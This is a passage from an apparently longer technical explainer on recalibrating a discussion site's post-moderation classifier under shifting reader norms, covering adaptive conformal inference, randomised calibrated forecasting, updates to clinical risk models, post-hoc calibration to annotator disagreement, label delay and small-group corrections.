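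Refitting on the old verdicts can also spoil a good update. If the new version has learned the 30% rate, the label "acceptable" has a score of 0.70, and the threshold is also 0.70. Every set then contains both labels, so coverage is 100% but the sets are useless. Replayed Calibration has the same weakness, because it would pull the updated probabilities back towards the old acceptance rate.

The site can keep its stored posts and update their labels by asking current readers to judge 200 of them per forum. Some posts also need replacing from time to time so that the stored set still resembles new posts.

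### Thresholds that follow incoming verdicts

If verdicts arrive continuously, the site can adjust its threshold without assuming exchangeability. Gibbs and Candès proposed a method for this, adaptive conformal inference, in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021). Let α be the miss rate that the site wants in the long run, here 0.10, and α_t the miss rate it aims for when it builds the prediction set for post t. After each verdict, the site computes

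α_{t+1} = α_t + γ × (α − err_t).

Here err_t is 1 if the set missed the verdict and 0 otherwise, and γ is a step size that the site chooses. Suppose γ is 0.01 and α_t is 0.10. After a miss, the new value is 0.10 + 0.01 × (0.10 − 1) = 0.091, so the next threshold is set for 90.9% coverage and the sets tend to grow. A hit instead raises the value by 0.001, to 0.101, and the sets tend to shrink, so it takes nine hits to offset one miss.

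Adding up all the steps gives the long-run guarantee. After T verdicts,

α_{T+1} − α_1 = γ × (0.10 × T − number of misses).

The left side can't become large because α_t turns back whenever it leaves the range from 0 to 1. Once α_t falls below 0, the set contains every label and can't miss, so α_t rises again. Once α_t exceeds 1, the set is empty and always misses, so α_t falls. If the site starts at 0.10 with γ = 0.01, the observed miss rate after T verdicts therefore differs from 10% by at most 91/T, which is about 0.9 percentage points after 10,000 verdicts and 9.1 points after 1,000. The bound requires no probabilistic assumptions, so it holds however the posts, the norm or the classifier change.

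The coverage guarantee applies only to the average over time. A site that outputs both labels for nine of every ten posts and an empty set for the tenth has 90% coverage, but its sets give no information about which label is correct. The documentation of tsbootstrap, a software package for time series, warns that the result at any single step can be wrong. Coverage can also be too low for one topic while higher coverage for another keeps the average on target.

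The step size γ determines how fast the threshold reacts. Suppose a changed norm raises the miss rate from 10% to 30%. With γ = 0.01, each verdict initially lowers α_t by 0.002 on average, so a fall from 0.10 to 0.05 takes at least 25 verdicts. With γ = 0.05, five verdicts might be enough, but every chance miss lowers α_t by 0.045. The site would need to know how fast the norm changes to choose γ well, so Gibbs and Candès (2022) added a step that tunes γ over time. They prove that their new method has small regret in every time interval of a given width, where regret is the amount by which its losses exceed those of the best choice in hindsight.

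### Calibration without predictive skill

Theorists have studied a similar problem in which a forecaster states a probability, sees the outcome and then makes the next forecast. In 1982, the statistician Philip Dawid proved that a forecaster who updates by Bayes' rule must be certain of being calibrated in the long run, but this certainty depends on the forecaster's own model. The site, for example, updated its model correctly by Bayes' rule but assumed a constant rate, and it estimated that 78% of readers accepted a joke when the true rate was 30%.

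No deterministic forecasting rule can guarantee calibration for every sequence of outcomes. Suppose readers reject a post whenever the forecast probability of acceptance is 0.5 or more, and accept it otherwise. Every forecast is then wrong by at least 0.5. In 1998, Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed that randomisation solves this. Their forecaster draws each forecast at random, with probabilities based on its past record. Its calibration error approaches zero for any sequence of outcomes, as long as each outcome doesn't depend on the current draw.

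Such a forecaster needs no information about the posts, so it can be calibrated over time without being able to tell good posts from bad ones. Like the classifier that always outputs the base rate, it can have a low ECE and still be useless for moderation. The site should therefore also check the Brier score after each correction.

### The record of clinical risk models

Medicine has more experience than most fields with updating deployed risk models. EuroSCORE, published in 1999, predicts the risk of death after heart surgery. *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* (Jenkins, Martin and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2013 study which found that patients' rapidly improving outcomes quickly made the model outdated. Its successor, EuroSCORE II, did not appear until 2012. The developers of QRISK, a British model of heart attack and stroke risk, now update it every year.

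Even a new model can be out of date. If a death rate falls steadily from 6% to 4% during five years of data collection, a model fitted to all five years is calibrated for a rate of about 5%. *Dynamic models to predict health outcomes* (Jenkins, Sperrin and colleagues, 2018) points out that yearly updates can also make a patient's calculated risk jump on the day of the update, although nothing about the patient has changed.

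Most clinical models of this kind add up weighted predictors, such as age and blood values, to get the log-odds of the outcome, ln(p/(1 − p)). The 2018 review describes several ways to update them, from the simplest to the most thorough.

- An intercept update adds one constant to all the log-odds.
- A slope update also multiplies the old log-odds by one number. With two classes, temperature scaling is a slope update without the constant.
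- An update of individual slopes also re-estimates the weights of some or all of the predictors.
- A full revision re-estimates the weights and tests whether to add new predictors.

Suppose the discussion site's classifier gives one post a 0.80 probability of being acceptable and another 0.20. The log-odds are 1.39 and −1.39. An intercept update of −1 changes the probabilities to 0.60 and 0.08. If the site also applies a slope of 0.5, they become 0.42 and 0.16. Both updates keep the posts in the same order. Neither can correct the probabilities if readers turn against one kind of joke and become more tolerant of swearing, because a post with the joke and a post with swearing that had the same old probability would get the same new one.

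*Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* (Levy, Coppa and colleagues, 2022) compared these updates on the records of COVID-19 patients in New York hospitals. The researchers developed three models on 7,346 patients from the first weeks of the pandemic, then simulated two years of use on 25,677 later patients.

1. Measure calibration on the latest 2,000 patients, and repeat after every 500 new ones.
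2. If the error exceeds 0.03, update the model on those 2,000 patients.
3. Wait 28 days before using the new version, because the models predict survival over 28 days and the outcomes are unknown until then.

They measured the integrated calibration index, the average distance between a smooth calibration curve and perfect calibration. The last column gives the AUROC of NOCOS, the hospitals' own regression model, for separating survivors from non-survivors.

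| Update | Error, NOCOS | Error, logistic regression | Error, decision trees | AUROC, NOCOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.119 | 0.116 | 0.109 | 0.758 |
| Intercept | 0.021 | 0.017 | 0.015 | 0.753 |
| Intercept and slope | 0.016 | 0.015 | 0.016 | 0.755 |
| Re-estimated, same predictors | 0.014 | 0.018 | 0.015 | 0.749 |
| Re-estimated, predictors chosen again | 0.019 | 0.016 | 0.017 | 0.758 |

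Adjusting one constant removed most of the error, and more thorough updates had no consistent advantage. This fits the change in the survival rate, which rose from 77% among the early patients to 89% among the later ones. That 12-point rise is almost the same as the error without updates. The ranking of patients hardly changed, so a hospital that monitored only AUROC would have missed the problem. Over a wide range of preferences about treatment, the models without updates would have led to worse decisions than the best policy of treating all patients alike.

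The simulation may be slightly too favourable because Levy and colleagues chose the window size and error threshold using data up to November 2021, which cover much of the test period. Its main result also may not apply to norms. If acceptance falls on one topic and rises on another, the overall rate may stay the same, and an intercept update would then do nothing.

The 2018 review describes Bayesian methods for updating a model with every new patient, using forgetting factors close to 1, such as 0.99. Each version makes only one prediction before it changes, so no single version has a test set. Jenkins, Martin and colleagues suggest testing the whole system instead, by recording each prediction before the outcome is known and checking the accumulated record. In Levy and colleagues' comparison, a Bayesian version of the logistic regression had an error of 0.024, slightly worse than the simpler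 updates.

### Adjustment or retraining for human judgements

The clinical models predict facts such as survival, but the site predicts judgements that readers disagree about. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (Bisharat, Skees and colleagues, 2026) tests how much a correction after training can reduce the mismatch with human judgements. Five crowdworkers had rated the severity of bullying in each of 9,553 Instagram comments, and all five chose the same level for only 4.1% of them.

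The researchers trained a classifier on the majority labels and corrected it in several ways. They computed the squared distance between its probabilities and the shares of annotators who chose each level. Even a perfect classifier would have an average squared distance of about 0.069, because five annotators are a small sample.

| Classifier | Squared distance | Share of removable distance removed |
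|---|---|---|
| Trained on majority labels | 0.294 | 0% |
| With temperature scaling on majority labels | 0.182 | 50% |
| With a more flexible correction on majority labels | 0.164 | 58% |
| With a 12-parameter correction on annotators' shares | 0.144 | 67% |
| Trained and corrected on annotators' shares | 0.137 | 70% |

Half of the gap that could be removed was overconfidence, which temperature scaling reduced without any information about disagreement. Retraining improved on the 12-parameter correction by only 3 percentage points and did not help with the 487 comments labeled "severe".

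The results were less uniform on two other datasets. Temperature scaling removed 63% of the removable distance on a set of ironic and non-ironic texts and 27% on a set of abusive messages to chatbots. The more flexible correction on annotators' shares removed the same 63% on the irony set but only 22% on the abuse set, while retraining removed 67% and 32%, respectively. The evidence supports trying temperature scaling first, but it does not support always skipping retraining.

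Bisharat and colleagues also found that the 12-parameter correction worked equally well with one label per comment as with five. This suits the discussion site, which collects one verdict per post, although the experiment used thousands of comments to make the correction. The correction improves the average match with human judgements but doesn't help identify the comments people disagree about. The classifier's uncertainty identified those comments with an AUROC of 0.54, which stayed close to chance after the correction.

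The study doesn't test a change over time, but its results suggest that if an update has made the site's classifier overconfident, a simple correction will remove much of the overconfidence. This correction wouldn't be enough if a norm had changed, because, like an intercept or slope update, it depends only on the classifier's probabilities. The site would then need either a separate correction for each topic or a classifier retrained on new verdicts.

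### Late, missing and scarce labels

All these corrections lag by at least the time that labels take to arrive. Levy and colleagues found that ignoring the 28-day delay in their simulation made the results look too good. If the site publishes 500 posts a day and waits ten days for verdicts, it publishes 5,000 posts after a change before the first verdict on any of them arrives. If coverage has fallen from 90% to 70%, the sets miss the reader's verdict on about 1,000 more of those posts than they would have at 90%.

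The classifier's decisions can also determine which posts get labeled. Suppose the site removes every post with a probability below 0.20 and collects verdicts only on published posts. If readers become more tolerant and would now accept half of the removed posts, the site won't find out. It can detect such a change by showing readers a random sample of the posts it would otherwise remove. If it samples one in 20 removed posts and one in 100 published posts, it should weight each verdict on a removed post by 20 and each verdict on a published post by 100.

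In medicine, a prediction can change the outcome. Reynard, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Advanced cardiovascular risk prediction in the emergency department*, plan to update a model that helps doctors decide which patients with chest pain can go home. They warn that using the model changes the relation between the predictors and the outcome, which degrades its performance. Suppose a model correctly predicts a 40% risk for a group of patients, and doctors respond with a treatment that halves it. A model refitted to the results would predict 20%. If doctors then stopped the treatment because the risk seemed low, the risk would return to 40%. Refitting calibrates the model under current treatment but doesn't show what would happen without it. The patient representatives asked that humans oversee the automatic updates at first, so the researchers plan to update every three months for a year,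 and then after every patient.

Small groups need their own corrections but have few labels. With fewer than nine stored examples, no finite threshold can guarantee 90% coverage. With 20, the true coverage still varies depending on which examples are stored, with a standard deviation of about 6 points. Shihab and colleagues measured a coverage loss of 4.8 points with 50 examples per task, 1.8 with 200 and 0.6 with 1,000.

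A single correction for everyone can leave a model closer to one group's judgments than another's, because a shared model gives one answer per text and can't match two groups that disagree. On the irony dataset, the majority verdicts of men and women differed for 26% of the texts. Training a classifier on the share of annotators who chose each label brought it closer to both groups than correcting a majority-trained one did, but it remained further from the women's judgments than from the men's. The difference in squared distance was 0.038, compared with 0.037 for the corrected classifier.

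The site can move each group's correction part of the way towards the correction for the whole site. The 2018 review describes a similar technique, in which re-estimated weights shrink towards the values from a simpler update. Suppose the intercept update estimated from 50 verdicts in a small forum is −1.0, while the estimate from all forums together is −0.4. If the site gives the forum's own estimate a weight of one third, it applies −0.6. This estimate varies less by chance than one from the 50 verdicts alone, but it adapts too slowly if the norm has changed only in that forum.
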